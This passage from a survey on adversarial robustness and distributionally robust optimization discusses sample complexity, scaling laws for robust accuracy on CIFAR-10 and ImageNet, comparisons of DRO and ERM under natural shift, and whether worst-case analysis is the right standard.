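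Prach and Lampert also investigated why robust learning needs so much data. They split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 together carry only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only these components reaches about 85% accuracy. A small attack can overwrite such faint signals. When they combined these components with the first 16, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy but robust training only 35%.

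They prove that this effect can be extreme. In their example, an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of a cube's $2^{d-1}$ corners, and one additional, tiny coordinate reveals the label. An ordinary learner uses the tiny coordinate and makes no errors. The attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust learner has to learn the rule corner by corner, which takes exponentially many examples. This is compatible with Hanneke and Shaeiri's result that $v/\tau$ examples suffice, because a class that contains all these rules has $v\ge2^{d-1}$.

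### Model size, computation and a possible floor

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a formula for the loss of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generative models. With $N$ weights and $n$ images, the formula is

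$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{C}{n^{b}}+E,$$

where the loss combines performance with and without an attack, and $E$ is what remains with unlimited weights and images. For a hypothetical generator whose images match real ones perfectly, they estimate $E\approx0.48$, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

According to the fit, if computation grows by a factor $c$, $N$ should grow by $c^{0.48}$ and $n$ by $c^{0.52}$. These powers equal $b/(a+b)$ and $a/(a+b)$, so they determine the ratio $a/b\approx1.08$ but not $a$ or $b$ individually. Progress towards the floor is slow. Their best network reached 73.7% after more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They estimate that human performance would require about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time.

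The fit also estimates how much shifted training data raises the floor. Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which is a squared Wasserstein distance between Gaussians fitted to features of the real and the synthetic images. At a distance of 1.76, close to that of their best generator, the estimated floor rises from 0.48 to 0.56. Theory also predicts a perturbation term that more examples cannot remove, but the fitted formula already allowed for such a term, so the fit estimates its size without testing whether it exists. The synthetic images are also not $n$ independent draws from the true distribution, because the generators were trained on CIFAR-10.

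To test whether the floor is real, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy is 90.5%, close to the fitted limit. With additional answers from the language model GPT-4, they judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. Excluding these images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

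However, human error can be higher than the robust benchmark. An attacked photograph of a horse may look like a deer to everyone, but some classifier can still label it correctly if no photograph of a deer could be turned into the same image by an allowed perturbation. Yang and colleagues measured gaps between classes that are large enough to rule out such a conflict among the CIFAR-10 training images. Estimates of the unavoidable part of the robust error therefore range from zero to about 10 points.

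On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off up to a billion weights and a billion images. The runs below show how much each change contributed under a 20-step gradient attack.

| Weights, relative to the smallest network | Training images | Images processed at low resolution | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 million | 256 million | 52.5% |
| about 2 | 1.3 million | 256 million | 54.7% |
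| about 2 | 13 million | 256 million | 56.1% |
| about 2 | 13 million | 789 million | 58.3% |
| about 4 | over 1 billion | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Ten times as many distinct images added only 1.4 points when training length stayed the same. In the last run, all three factors changed at once. The additional images also came from other classes or from the web, so these gains do not give an exponent in $n$.

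*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a line to the average success rate of attacks, which falls by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. The average covers random noise, masks and common image corruptions, which are not worst-case attacks on a particular network. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion weights, so it can only describe networks within the range of sizes studied.

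*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that earlier work had not settled whether larger language models are more robust. Many attacks succeed more often when the attacker spends more computation, so tests that fix the attacker's computation support only limited conclusions. Text also has no generally accepted counterpart to the radius $r$. Estimating a minimax rate would require fixing the set of permitted changes and varying $n$, so a curve of attack success against model size does not estimate one.

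### ERM and robust methods under natural shift

In the earlier results on reweighting and Wasserstein shifts, ordinary ERM often does as well as DRO, or nearly as well. These results give little reason to expect DRO to do much better than ERM under natural shifts.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) found that carefully tuned ERM did about as well as specialised methods on seven image benchmarks. For tabular data, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares several methods that work without group labels. The table gives their average scores over five data sets, where higher is better.

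| Method | Mean score | Worst score | Data sets on which the worst score beats ERM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| neural network, ERM | 72.1 | 44.7 | |
| DRO, $\chi^2$ ball | 70.0 | 47.8 | 4 of 5 |
| DRO, bounded density ratio | 69.1 | 45.6 | 3 of 5 |
| DRO, KL ball | 69.0 | 43.2 | 2 of 5 |
| boosted decision trees, ordinary training | 72.9 | 46.0 | 4 of 5 |

The best DRO method gained 3.1 points in the worst score and lost 2.1 in the mean. The results varied widely between data sets. The KL ball raised the worst score from 50.1 to 59.7 on data about online shoppers, but lowered it from 28.5 to 19.4 on data about loan defaults. Switching to decision trees improved the worst score more than two of the three DRO methods did, without lowering the mean.

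Some studies report larger benefits. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), DRO with a KL ball improved performance on shifted test data by 36% over ordinary training, and Wasserstein DRO improved it by 24%. But ordinary training with additional data from a diffusion model did better than DRO with the KL ball. In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025), the paper's own robust method performed best on most of the 14 tabular data sets tested. The selection favoured data with strong shifts, unbalanced classes or heavy-tailed responses, where robust methods would be expected to help.

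These comparisons cannot test the theory's exponents. A test would have to vary $n$ and measure the distance between the training and test distributions. Measuring that distance would also show whether the test distribution lies inside the ball used in training.

### Is the worst case the right standard?

The main objection to worst-case analysis of natural shifts is that nobody chooses such a shift to maximise the loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* attributes the weaker result of Wasserstein DRO partly to unrealistically extreme adversaries and partly to the approximations the method needs. In the stock-planning simulation of Li and colleagues, DRO generally had lower total costs than ERM when planners underestimated the rise in demand. When they overestimated it and advance orders were cheap, DRO ordered so much stock that it cost substantially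 more than ERM.

The objection is much weaker when an intelligent attacker chooses the perturbation. The re-tests with AutoAttack showed that a defence can withstand weak attacks and fail against stronger ones. RobustBench therefore invites attacks designed for a particular defence and seeks the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated.

Even then, the worst case within a small radius may be too narrow a standard. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine kinds of attack and 20 attack strengths, in which the worst-case accuracy over all attacks was below that of random guessing. Training against one kind of attack does give some protection against others. Wang and colleagues' largest network was trained only against changes of up to $4/255$ per colour value, but it was also 70.4% accurate under attacks of Euclidean length 2.

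Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) went beyond small changes in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks in the study each agreed with people about half the time. Their average had to be one half, because exactly one of two disagreeing networks matches each answer. The results for 17 other robust networks that were not used to generate the images are more informative. These networks agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

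*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) develops compromises between average and worst-case performance. One requires a classifier to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them, and another minimises a high quantile of the risk across environments instead of the maximum. These criteria suit shifts that arise by chance, but they offer less protection against an attacker, who can search for the rare perturbations they exclude.
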